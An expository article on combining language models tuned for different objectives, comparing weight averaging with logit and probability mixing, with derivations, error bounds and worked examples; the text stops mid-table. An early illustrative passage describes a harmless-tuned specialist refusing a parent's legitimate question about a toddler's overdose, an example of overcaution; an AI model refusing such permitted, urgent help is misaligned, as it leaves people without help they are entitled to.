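# Weight averaging and output mixing for balancing alignment objectives

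## Two ways to combine models tuned for different objectives

A developer who wants a language model to serve several objectives, such as helping users and avoiding harm, can tune a separate copy of the model for each objective and then combine the copies. Weight averaging merges them into a single new model by averaging their parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Output mixing keeps the copies separate, runs them on the same text and combines their predictions of the next word. In both methods, a coefficient sets each copy's share in the combination, and the developer can change the coefficients to shift the balance between objectives without further training.

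Suppose a company runs an advice line about medicines. It tunes two copies of a general-purpose model (the reference model) to make two specialist models, one helpful and one harmless. The helpful specialist answers nearly every question in full, even from someone who plainly means to poison a neighbour. The harmless specialist refuses to answer that person, but it also refuses to answer a parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous after their toddler has just swallowed some. The company wants something between the two, and it will want a different balance when it opens the service to hospital pharmacists.

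Real models show this conflict too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate human judgements for the two objectives. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse of two. Models trained mainly to predict one set of judgements did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both sets helped considerably, especially with larger models. But in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that a model trained to judge both qualities often does worse than one trained to judge a single quality.

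Changing the balance between objectives can have a subtle effect on the text a model writes. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a model's replies to a request for a sexually explicit scene at two settings. When harmlessness counts four times as much as helpfulness, the model flatly refuses. When the two count equally, it still declines but offers to write a romantic scene instead. On a benign question, both settings produce useful advice that differs mostly in tone.

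### From scores to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the last step of this computation as a linear projection from the network's internal representation to the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Token v with logit z(v) therefore gets the probability exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called next-token sampling, then adds the token to the text and starts again.

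To tune a model for an objective, developers commonly use a reward model: a second network, trained on human choices between pairs of replies, that gives any reply a number. Tuning adjusts the first model's parameters until its replies earn higher numbers. The difficulty is that a reward model makes mistakes, and hard optimisation tends to find them. The usual safeguard, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is a penalty for departing from the reference model. Training then maximises

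average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model),

where β sets how strict the penalty is. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. If the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half and the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19 nats. It is zero only when the distributions agree.

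*Safe RLHF* (2023) follows the typical practice of applying the reward only at the last token of the reply and the penalty at every token. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so each further gain in reward required a larger increase in divergence. The penalty acts on the model's predictions and does not directly limit how far its parameters move, which matters for weight averaging.

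### Three formulas

Let θ₁ be the parameters of the helpful specialist, θ₂ the parameters of the harmless specialist, and f(x; θ) the logits that a model with parameters θ computes on the text x. Let a, between 0 and 1, be the coefficient of the harmless specialist.

| Method | Next-token probabilities | Models run per token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | softmax[ f(x; (1−a)θ₁ + aθ₂) ] | 1 |
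| Logit mixing | softmax[ (1−a) f(x; θ₁) + a f(x; θ₂) ] | 2 |
| Probability averaging | (1−a) softmax[ f(x; θ₁) ] + a softmax[ f(x; θ₂) ] | 2 |

With more than two specialists, each gets its own coefficient, and the coefficients are normally non-negative and add up to one. Output mixing has two forms, logit mixing and probability averaging.

Weight averaging and logit mixing differ only in whether the averaging happens before or after applying f. The two methods would be identical if f were linear in the parameters. Neural networks are far from linear, so the methods agree only approximately, and only when the specialists are close together in parameter space.

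The two forms of output mixing can give different results. For example, a user asks something risky, and the reply could open with one of three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" or "That". The helpful specialist gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and the harmless specialist gives 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. With a = 0.5, probability averaging yields 0.455, 0.455 and 0.09. Logit mixing takes the geometric mean of each pair of probabilities and rescales, which yields about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. "That", which could begin a middle course such as "That depends on why you ask", is therefore much more likely under logit mixing. Probability averaging is equivalent to picking one of the two specialists at random to supply each token, whereas logit mixing favours tokens that neither specialist rates as very improbable. The result of weight averaging can't be calculated from these probabilities, so finding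 it requires building the averaged model and running it.

Output mixing is the older idea. Researchers have averaged the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble, for decades, and *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) traces the arithmetic version to work on mixtures published in 1991. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed the value of averaging the parameters of models fine-tuned for one task under different training settings, and *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) extended this to models tuned for different rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) instead combines such models by mixing their logits. Shi, Chen and colleagues derived this method, multi-objective decoding, from the KL-penalised training objective.

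Papers use "ensemble" for two different operations, and a finding about one may not apply to the other. Wortsman and colleagues averaged logits, while *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) use the word for a weighted sum of probabilities. Lotfi and colleagues got consistently better results from probabilities than from logits. However, *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) cites an older argument that multiplying distributions, the operation behind logit mixing, suits large vocabularies better than adding them.

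"Merging" can also mean two different things when the specialists are adapters. An adapter is a small set of added parameters, often a product of two thin matrices B and A, trained while the main model stays fixed. Lotfi and colleagues average the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiply the averages. With two adapters and equal coefficients, this gives a quarter of (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which includes the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that appear in neither specialist. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) instead averages the products, giving half of B₁A₁ plus half of B₂A₂. Only the second method is equivalent to averaging the two full models' parameters.

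All these formulas use the same coefficients for every prompt. Some newer systems compute separate coefficients for each input, which is called routing. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) uses routing on the grounds that fixed combinations ignore the prompt's context.

### What each method requires

Weight averaging needs specialists with the same architecture, because every parameter in one model must have a counterpart in the other. The specialists must also be trained from the same starting point. Two networks trained separately from scratch can compute much the same thing with their internal parts arranged quite differently, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated quantities. Shi and colleagues give an example in which averaging fails even though the two models have identical outputs. In an attention layer, which relates tokens to one another, two matrices affect the output only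 through their product. Reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but an equal average of the original and the reversed copy sets both matrices to zero.

Specialists tuned from one reference model usually avoid such mismatches because tuning moves the parameters only a modest distance, but Wortsman and colleagues warn that high learning rates can move a model into a region where averaging no longer works. In their survey *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) conclude that current merging techniques are ineffective for models from different families, such as LLaMA and Qwen, whose parameters are incompatible.

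Output mixing has looser requirements than weight averaging. The specialists must share a vocabulary, so that the thousandth logit refers to the same token in each, and the operator needs the full list of scores at every step. The specialists can differ in architecture and size. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which is impossible with weight averaging. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* proposes a way to combine models that divide text into different tokens, which would relax the vocabulary requirement. These conditions are enough for the arithmetic to make sense, but the derivation that justifies logit mixing as a way to balance rewards also assumes that all specialists were tuned against the same reference model.

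### Curves, fronts and preferences

Researchers measure how a combination balances the objectives by having it answer a fixed set of prompts and scoring the replies on each objective. Repeating this for a range of coefficients gives the method's trade-off curve. The two methods below, P and Q, and their scores out of ten are invented. Both curves start at the helpful specialist and end at the harmless one.

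| Coefficient of harmless specialist | P: helpfulness | P: harmlessness | Q: helpfulness | Q: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

P beats Q on both scores at a coefficient of 0.5, but Q beats P on both at 0.75. A result is on the Pareto front if no other attainable result improves one objective without worsening another. Here the front consists of P's results at 0.25 and 0.5, Q's result at 0.75, and the results of the two specialists. The curves cross, so the better method depends on which balance the company wants.

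Claims of Pareto optimality need care. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true Pareto front is unknown in real applications, since better data or a better training algorithm might extend it, so they define the front relative to a given training procedure. Karouzos and Aletras count a result as non-dominated if no other result from the same method improves one score without lowering the other. All five of P's results meet this criterion, including the one that Q dominates.

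Instead of combining the models, the company could send each question to one of its two specialists at random. Sending half to each would give average scores of 5.5 and 6, and other proportions would trace the straight line between the specialists. (These averages make the arrangement look better than it is, because half the worried parents would still meet a refusal.) A method of combining the models is therefore useful only if its trade-off curve rises above that line. Rame and colleagues adopt a similar condition as a working hypothesis: the averaged model earns at least the weighted average of the specialists' rewards on every objective.

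The coefficient is a setting, distinct from the target preference, which is how much the user cares about each objective. For a user who cares equally about both and adds up the two scores, the best coefficient with P is 0.5, for a total of 14. With Q it is 0.75, which also gives 14, while 0.5 seems natural but gives only 12. Rame and colleagues suggest either setting the coefficient equal to the preference or trying several values on held-out prompts.

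### The alternative: retraining for each balance

A developer can also train directly for the desired balance. Usually this means combining the rewards into one, say 0.6 times the helpfulness reward plus 0.4 times the harmlessness reward, and tuning the reference model on it with the same KL penalty. Karouzos and Aletras still describe training a separate model for each weighted combination of rewards as a standard approach. Another version trains one model on a chosen mixture of data. This is awkward because, as *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) explains, the developer must choose the proportions, the order of the stages, the learning rate and the stopping point together, although some objectives stop improving long before others.

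The main drawback of retraining is the number of training runs. Small changes in preference can call for quite different models, so a developer has to train a separate model for each of many closely spaced balances. In steps of one tenth, two objectives have 11 possible balances, three have 66 and four have 286. Combining specialists takes one training run per objective and then covers every balance between them. If the developer knows in advance the one balance it wants and never expects to change it, retraining takes one run, while training two specialists takes two.

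Retraining is the most important baseline for both methods, because it optimises the desired balance directly, while combining models is only an attempt to approximate it. Combined models can still outperform retrained ones, since each retrained model comes from an imperfect training run, and Rame and colleagues report an image-generation experiment in which the averaged models did better. Other options now include Karouzos and Aletras's method, which jointly trains one adapter per objective in a single run and varies the balance during training, so that the adapters learn from replies produced by their own mixtures.

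## Mixing model outputs at each token

Logit mixing has a stronger theoretical basis than weight averaging. If each specialist is the best possible model for its own reward, mixing them gives the same model as perfect retraining on the combined reward. This argument treats a reply as a single choice among all possible replies, but real systems write one token at a time, so in practice logit mixing is also an approximation.

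### The best model for a combined reward

Take one prompt, and let P(y) be the probability that a model gives to a whole reply y. Write P₀ for the reference model, and P₁ and P₂ for the specialists. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from P₀. If training could reach any distribution over replies, the best one would give each reply the probability

P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

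where R(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the training objective with this formula in hand. For any model P it equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from the distribution above. The first term does not depend on P, and the divergence is zero only when P is that distribution. Training therefore tilts the reference model towards high rewards. If one reply earns β more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

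The formula also works backwards. If a specialist is optimal, its reward is

Rᵢ(y) = β log( Pᵢ(y) / P₀(y) ) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it has no effect on which replies are better.

Now suppose a user's target preference gives the two rewards importance u₁ and u₂, which add up to one. The best model for u₁R₁ + u₂R₂ is proportional to P₀ · exp((u₁R₁ + u₂R₂)/β). Replacing each reward by its expression in terms of the specialists gives

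P₀ · (P₁/P₀)^u₁ · (P₂/P₀)^u₂ = P₁^u₁ · P₂^u₂.

The reference model cancels out, leaving the weighted geometric mean of the specialists. In this ideal case, the coefficients equal the target preference, and the operator can compute the mix without the reward models or the reference model.

No real specialist is exactly optimal for the reward its developers intended. However, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) points out that every trained specialist is exactly optimal for its implicit reward, β log(Pᵢ/P₀). The geometric mean is therefore exactly optimal for the weighted sum of the implicit rewards. If the harmless specialist has learned to refuse any question that mentions tablets, the mix partly inherits that habit.

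### When the reference model stays in the mix

The reference model cancels only because both specialists trained under the same penalty and the preferences add up to one. Suppose specialist i trained under its own penalty βᵢ, and the user wants the combined reward under a penalty β. The same substitution now gives

P₀^(1 − a₁ − a₂) · P₁^a₁ · P₂^a₂, with aᵢ = uᵢβᵢ/β.

For example, suppose the helpful specialist was trained with a penalty of 0.1 and the harmless one with a looser penalty of 0.05. For equal preferences and a target penalty of 0.1, the right exponents are 0.5 for the helpful specialist, 0.25 for the harmless one and 0.25 for the reference model. The harmless specialist gets a smaller exponent because each unit of reward moved it further during training. Mixing the two specialists equally in effect counts harmlessness twice as heavily as helpfulness. Reward models that score on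 different scales cause the same problem, because doubling the scale of a reward has the same effect as halving its penalty.

The coefficients can also add up to more than one. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned models to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for short reasoning. Their target was the first reward plus w times the second, so the coefficients added up to 1 + w and the reference model's exponent was −w. With w = 1, the formula multiplies the two specialists' probabilities and divides by the reference model's. They tried four values of w. At the three largest, the mix recovered all of the reward that a retrained model gained. At the two largest, about 2.3 and 4, it also overshot, producing shorter reasoning than the retrained model.

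### Decoding-time realignment

The simplest mix of this kind has only one specialist. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used it to change the strength of the KL penalty after training. Their method, DeRa, takes a model trained under penalty β and approximates the model that training under β/λ would have produced. At each token it samples from

softmax[ λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₀ ],

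where z₁ and z₀ are the logits of the aligned model and the reference model. Setting λ to zero recovers the reference model, and setting it to one recovers the aligned model. Values above one correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

If a reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and an aligned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the mix with λ = 0.5 gives about 0.67 and 0.33. With λ = 2, it gives about 0.94 and 0.06, which is further from the reference model than the aligned model is.

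Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the mixed model complied. At λ = 1/6, its response expressed disapproval of crime but still offered an overview, and at λ = 1, the response warned against the idea. At λ = 10, the model refused, but its text was becoming incoherent.

One test of the approximation used a summarising model trained with β = 0.1. It varied λ from 0.5 to 10 and compared each mix with a separate model retrained at the matching penalty. A larger language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models followed each other closely, even above λ = 1. The mixes indicated that the original penalty was too strict, and retraining confirmed this.

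Liu and colleagues got less favourable results on a second measure, which was how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. The mixed and retrained models agreed well for small λ but agreed less as λ grew. This is expected, because mixing multiplies any error in the aligned model's logits by λ. The safest way to use large values is therefore the one Liu and colleagues propose, which is to find a promising penalty by mixing and then retrain once at that value. DeRa runs two models for every token, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to get the same control from a single model.

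Hamidieh and colleagues apply the same adjustment to mixes of several specialists. They multiply the combined departure from the reference model by a strength γ, so the reference model's exponent is 1 − γ when the coefficients add up to one. Some training methods, such as GRPO, make this necessary. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. It divides each reward by its standard deviation, so a model retrained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference model as any specialist does. A mix moves less because the specialists' departures partly cancel. The average of two unrelated departures of equal size is about 71% as long as each one, and the average of four is half as long.

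Their correction compares how far the specialists depart from the reference model with how far their combination does, measured on the reference model's replies, and needs no further training. It set γ to 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00 in three of their mixes, which had two, four and eight specialists respectively. For mixes of four or more GRPO specialists, it closed most of the remaining gap in reward to the retrained models. It closed about half the gap for specialists trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of fixed replies without a separate reward model. Specialists trained with methods that preserve the reward's scale did well at γ = 1.

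### Geometric and arithmetic means

The derivation supports mixing logits, not averaging probabilities. Suppose a reply can be a full answer, a cautious answer or a refusal. The helpful specialist assigns these probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the harmless specialist assigns them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

With equal coefficients, the geometric means are √0.06, √0.09 and √0.06, or about 0.245, 0.300 and 0.245. Dividing by their sum, 0.79, gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The cautious answer is now the most probable, although neither specialist gives it the highest probability. The arithmetic means are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which make the cautious answer the least probable.

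The implied rewards show why the geometric mean is right here. Suppose the reference model gives each reply a probability of one third and β is 1. Compared with the full answer, the cautious one scores log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, lower on helpfulness and log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10, higher on harmlessness. For a user who cares equally about both, the cautious answer's average reward is about 0.20 higher.

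In this example, the arithmetic mean falls only slightly short of the optimum on the training objective. The shortfall is β times the arithmetic mean's KL divergence from the geometric mean, which is only 0.014 nats. The shortfall grows as the models disagree more, and for the "Sure", "Sorry" and "That" example in the previous section, the same calculation gives about 0.15 nats.

The geometric mean has its own weakness, because a very low probability from one specialist can nearly rule out a reply. If the helpful specialist gives a good reply a probability of 0.5 and the harmless one mistakenly gives it 0.0001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.25 and the geometric mean, before rescaling, is about 0.007. The developer may want this effect from a safety specialist, but it makes errors in very small probabilities matter much more in logit mixing than in probability averaging.

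### Other penalties lead to other means

The geometric mean is tied to the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues extend the derivation to a family of penalties called f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f applied to the ratio P(y)/P₀(y) and averaged over the reference model's replies. The usual KL penalty has f(x) = x log x. In general, the best model for the combined reward is

P₀ · g( u₁ f′(P₁/P₀) + u₂ f′(P₂/P₀) − Z ),

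where f′ is the derivative of f, g is the inverse of f′, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The recipe is to transform each specialist's ratio to the reference model, average the results and transform back. The table applies the rules to the three replies above, with Z left out of the formula and the results rescaled at the end.

| Penalty | Resulting mean | Full answer, cautious answer, refusal |
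|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Arithmetic | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |
| KL (tuned model ‖ reference) | Geometric | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 |
| α-divergence with α = 0.5 | Power mean with exponent −0.5 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 |
| KL (reference ‖ tuned model) | Harmonic | 0.27, 0.47, 0.27 |

Probability averaging can be derived from a chi-squared penalty. Under this penalty, f′ is a straight line, so the formula reduces to the arithmetic mean, provided that no specialist has reduced any reply's probability to zero.

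Shi and colleagues exclude the chi-squared penalty because of that proviso. They require f′ to fall without limit as a probability approaches zero, which keeps every reply possible and so preserves the information about its reward. Their example of what can go wrong has no penalty. The helpful specialist always gives reply A, which scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the harmless specialist always gives reply B, which scores the reverse. Of two other replies, C and D, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. The reply that scores 0.5 is best for a user who weights the objectives equally, but the specialists behave identically whether it is C or D, so no method that works only from the specialists, including weight averaging, can find it.

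Dropping Z is harmless for the usual KL penalty because it only multiplies every probability by the same factor. For the harmonic mean, Z is inside the transformation, so dropping it changes the proportions. If the reference model gives each of the three replies a probability of one third, the exact optimum in the last row is about 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23.

### The multi-objective decoding algorithm

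Multi-objective decoding (MOD), by Shi and colleagues, searches for a single high-scoring reply rather than sampling one at random. The operator chooses the coefficients, a maximum length and the number K of partial replies to keep. The procedure with the usual KL penalty is as follows.

1. Start with the prompt and an empty reply.
2. Run every specialist on the prompt and each partial reply to get its probabilities for the next token.
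3. Extend each partial reply with every token in the vocabulary. Score each extension by the weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the specialists give to the whole reply so far.
4. Keep the K extensions with the highest scores. If one of them has reached an end marker or the maximum length, set it aside as complete.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no partial replies remain, then return the complete reply with the highest score.

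With K = 1, the algorithm picks the token with the highest mixed logit at every step. For other penalties, only the score changes, which becomes the general formula above without Z, so the algorithm may also need to run the reference model.

Shi and colleagues prove that, among replies that reach a certain combined reward, the highest-scoring reply has the highest probability under the reference model. If another reply had at least as much reward and a higher reference probability, its score would be higher too, which is a contradiction. The required reward is whatever the highest-scoring reply earns, not a level the user sets, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A search that keeps only K partial replies can also miss the highest-scoring reply.

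MOD returns one reply instead of defining a distribution to sample from, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Without that measurement, it is harder to check whether high reward scores come from exploiting the reward models' mistakes. They offered sample replies as evidence instead. An operator who wants a distribution can sample from the mixed logits, as DeRa does.

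### How much imperfect specialists matter

Shi and colleagues also bound the damage that imperfect specialists can do. If V is the value of the mixed model and V_best that of the optimal one, then

V_best − V ≤ 2 exp(C) · L.

The left side is the KL divergence of the mixed model from the optimal one, in nats. Multiplying it by β converts it to units of reward.

L measures how well the specialists were trained. It is the largest gap, over all specialists, prompts and replies, between the log-probabilities that the trained specialist and the optimal specialist give a reply. C measures how far the specialists have moved from the reference model. It is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the reference model from each specialist, both as trained and at the optimum.

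Both constants can be large. L covers whole replies, so small errors add up. If every token's log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, a 300-token reply is off by 3. L also depends on the worst case over all replies, including those no model would ever generate.

Shi and colleagues regard C as a small constant because the penalty and early stopping keep specialists near the reference model. But C measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty, so the guarantee weakens as the harmless specialist gets better at refusing. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous question 60% of the time and the specialist answers it once in ten thousand attempts. The divergence that training penalises can then be as low as 0.92 nats, while C must be at least 4.9 nats, so exp(C) is at least about 130.

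The exponential is unnecessary. If every specialist's log-probabilities are within L of their optimal values, their weighted average is too. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one shifts the log-probabilities by at most another L, so the divergence is at most 2L. Hamidieh and colleagues prove a more general result, which in this case gives both 2L and a second bound of L²/2. The second is tighter when L is below 4. With L = 0.1 and C = 2, the original bound is about 1.5 nats and the L²/2 bound is 0.005 nats.

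Even this is a worst case. Hamidieh and colleagues show that for small errors the divergence is roughly half the variance of the error in log-probability, taken over replies that the mix produces. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.125 nats, however large the specialists' errors are on replies the mix never produces. They also explain that this estimate can fail because a rare reply that exploits the target reward may be missing from the sample and still dominate the true divergence.

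### From whole replies to single tokens

All the results so far, including the error bounds, concern the geometric mean of the probabilities of whole replies. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible reply. MOD avoids this sum by searching, while DeRa and other sampling methods take the geometric mean one token at a time and rescale at every step. Shi and colleagues list possible losses from working token by token as a limitation of their method.

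A two-token reply is enough to show the difference. For the first token, both specialists give a and b a probability of 0.5 each. After a, one specialist gives c and d probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After b, both specialists give c and d 0.5 each.

| Reply | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Exact mix | Token-by-token mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
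| a, d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b, c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b, d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The exact mix takes the geometric mean of the two specialists' probabilities for each whole reply, which is 0.15 for each reply that starts with "a" and 0.25 for each reply that starts with "b". These values sum to 0.8, so after normalizing, the exact mix starts with "a" 0.30/0.8 = 37.5% of the time. The token-by-token mix starts with "a" 50% of the time, because both specialists give the first token the same probabilities.

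The two mixes differ because the token-by-token mix rescales the probabilities at each step. After *a*, the geometric means of the two continuations are 0.3 each and add up to 0.6, while after *b* they add up to 1. The exact mix keeps the factor of 0.6, which lowers the probability of *a* because no continuation after it suits both objectives. The token-by-token mix rescales 0.6 to 1 and loses that information. Each specialist's probability for *a* also reflects training in which the same specialist generated the rest of the reply, but a mix doesn't fully follow either specialist's preferred continuation.

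In this example the token-by-token mix diverges from the exact one by only 0.03 nats, but a long reply has many points at which the specialists can disagree. Hamidieh and colleagues show that, in general, the exact probability of a reply equals its token-by-token probability times the product of the totals at each token, divided by a constant. With non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, each total is at most 1 and equals 1 only where the specialists agree. The exact mix therefore favours replies on which the specialists agree throughout.

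MOD's search recovers some of this when K is greater than one, because it compares scores without rescaling them. With K = 2, it keeps both a and b after the first step, and replies starting with b then score 0.25, compared with 0.15 for those starting with a. With K = 1, a and b tie at the first token, and the search may keep a instead of b. In longer replies, the disagreement can come after the search has discarded the better beginning.

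### Attempts to close the gap

The relation between the two mixes suggests correcting the token-by-token mix by sampling many replies from it and reweighting each by the product of its totals. Hamidieh and colleagues did this to test how much the gap matters. They combined two, four and eight specialists tuned from a 0.6-billion-parameter model on simple measurable rewards such as readability. For each of 16 prompts, they drew 64 replies of up to 96 tokens. At γ = 1, the token-by-token mix diverged from the exact one by 0.62 nats per reply with two specialists, 1.10 with four and 1.59 with eight.

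The correction did not help. It changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the exact mix was further than the token-by-token mix from a model retrained on the combined reward, and the difference was significant in five. The exact mix is only optimal for perfect specialists, so removing only one approximation does not necessarily help. However, the experiment was small. With eight specialists and the stronger setting of γ, the 64 replies had an effective sample size of about 7 after reweighting. The replies were also 96 tokens long, which gives fewer opportunities for late conflicts than long reasoning or advice does.

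Another approach uses value functions, which are networks that estimate, at each token, the reward that the rest of the reply is likely to bring. *MAVIS* (2025) trains one for each objective, adds up their estimates, weighted by the user's preferences, and uses the sum to adjust the reference model's token probabilities. To save time, it evaluates only the tokens that the reference model ranks highest.

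Separate value functions do not remove the problem in the two-token example. According to a theorem in *MAVIS*, tilting the reference model by one objective's exact value function gives the optimal specialist for that objective. Adding several such value functions is therefore equivalent to mixing the specialists' logits, and the mixture again starts with "a" half the time. The practical gain is that the developer trains a value function for each objective instead of tuning a whole model.

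The estimates do help if they all assume the same continuation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the value of a partial reply as the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest. Suppose the reference model gives all four replies in the example equal probability. A weighted sum of these values then scales "a" down by exactly the missing factor of 0.6 and restores the 37.5%. The result is exact here only because both replies that start with "a" earn the same combined reward. In general, the reference model poorly predicts what a tuned model will write, so the estimate is approximate. At each step, the method also looks for the coefficients under which the reply does worst and optimises the reply under those, rather than under coefficients chosen by the user. This protects the objective that is furthest behind.

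*Collab* (2025) selects one token at each step instead of averaging. For each possible next token and each specialist, it estimates how much target reward the token would eventually earn if that specialist continued the reply, then adds the token with the highest estimate. In the two-token example, it would always start with b, because b leads to a higher combined reward whichever specialist continues. The method therefore takes later conflicts into account, but it always picks the best token, whereas the exact mix would still choose a 37.5% of the time.

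## Why averaging weights can imitate an average of outputs

A calculus argument links weight averaging to logit mixing. When the specialists are close together in parameter space, the weight-averaged model's output is nearly the average of their outputs. The derivation behind logit mixing does not itself justify averaging parameters, because it combines only the specialists' probabilities.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters a network passes through late in a single training run. Rame and colleagues restated the argument for models tuned for different rewards.

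### The Taylor argument

Let f(θ) be the value of one output of the network on one text, such as the logit of the token "Sorry". As before, θ₁ is the helpful specialist, θ₂ is the harmless one and a is the coefficient of θ₂, so the averaged parameters are θₐ = (1−a)θ₁ + aθ₂. Let d = θ₂ − θ₁ be the step from the helpful specialist to the harmless one. Then θ₁ = θₐ − a·d and θ₂ = θₐ + (1−a)·d.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value there, its slope and its curvature. Let s be the slope of f at θₐ in the direction d, and c its curvature (the second derivative) in that direction. Then

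f(θ₁) = f(θₐ) − a·s + ½a²·c + …

f(θ₂) = f(θₐ) + (1−a)·s + ½(1−a)²·c + …

To get the mixed output, multiply the first line by 1−a and the second by a, then add them. The slope terms are −a(1−a)s and +a(1−a)s, which cancel. The curvature terms add up to ½a(1−a)c. This leaves

mixed output − merged output = ½a(1−a)·c + smaller terms.

The slope s is proportional to the distance between the specialists, while c is proportional to its square. Halving this distance therefore roughly halves the difference between their outputs but divides the gap between mixing and merging by four. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap is at most ½a(1−a) times the largest curvature times the squared distance, plus terms that grow with the cube of the distance. The gaps measured in the paper correlated strongly with this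 quantity.

The cancellation only requires the coefficients to add up to one, so it works for any number of specialists and also when one of the models is the reference model. It also works for a coefficient above one, which moves beyond a specialist instead of between two models, but the error is then larger. For example, going twice as far from the reference model as the specialist is means a = 2, so the factor ½a(1−a) is −1, eight times its size at the midpoint.

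Rame and colleagues add that if the reward is a smooth function of the output, the merged and mixed models' rewards also differ by an amount of the order of the squared distance. The average reward of randomly sampled replies is smooth in this sense, but the reward of a single reply built by always taking the most probable token is not, because a tiny change in the logits can switch one token and change the rest of the reply. In their lemma, they also assume that the distance is close to zero, but they don't say how close it must be.

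Izmailov and colleagues tested the argument on an image classifier. They averaged the parameters of models collected during 20 epochs of training, then compared the merged model's predictions with the average of the collected models' predictions (the ensemble). The class probabilities differed by 0.079, compared with 0.126 between one collected model and the next. The merged model and the ensemble gave the same label to 95.26% of the images, while consecutive models agreed on at most 87.33%.

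If the collected models scatter independently around their average, each lies about 0.126/√2, or 0.089, from it. The merged model, with a gap of 0.079, would then be only slightly closer to the ensemble than a typical member, which is weak evidence that it imitates the ensemble. The agreement on labels is better evidence, although it ignores how confident the predictions were.

### A network with two parameters

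The smallest network that shows the gap between averaging weights and mixing outputs has two parameters, u and v, and the output u·v·x. One specialist has the parameters (2, 1) and the other has (1, 2). At x = 1, both output 2, so every mix of their outputs is also 2. Averaging their parameters gives (1.5, 1.5), which outputs 2.25.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the gap exactly:

merged output − mixed output = −a(1−a)·Δu·Δv,

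where Δu and Δv are the differences between the specialists' parameters. Here Δu is −1, Δv is 1 and a is 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. The table gives other pairs, all with equal coefficients.

| Specialists (u, v) | Their outputs | Mixed output | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
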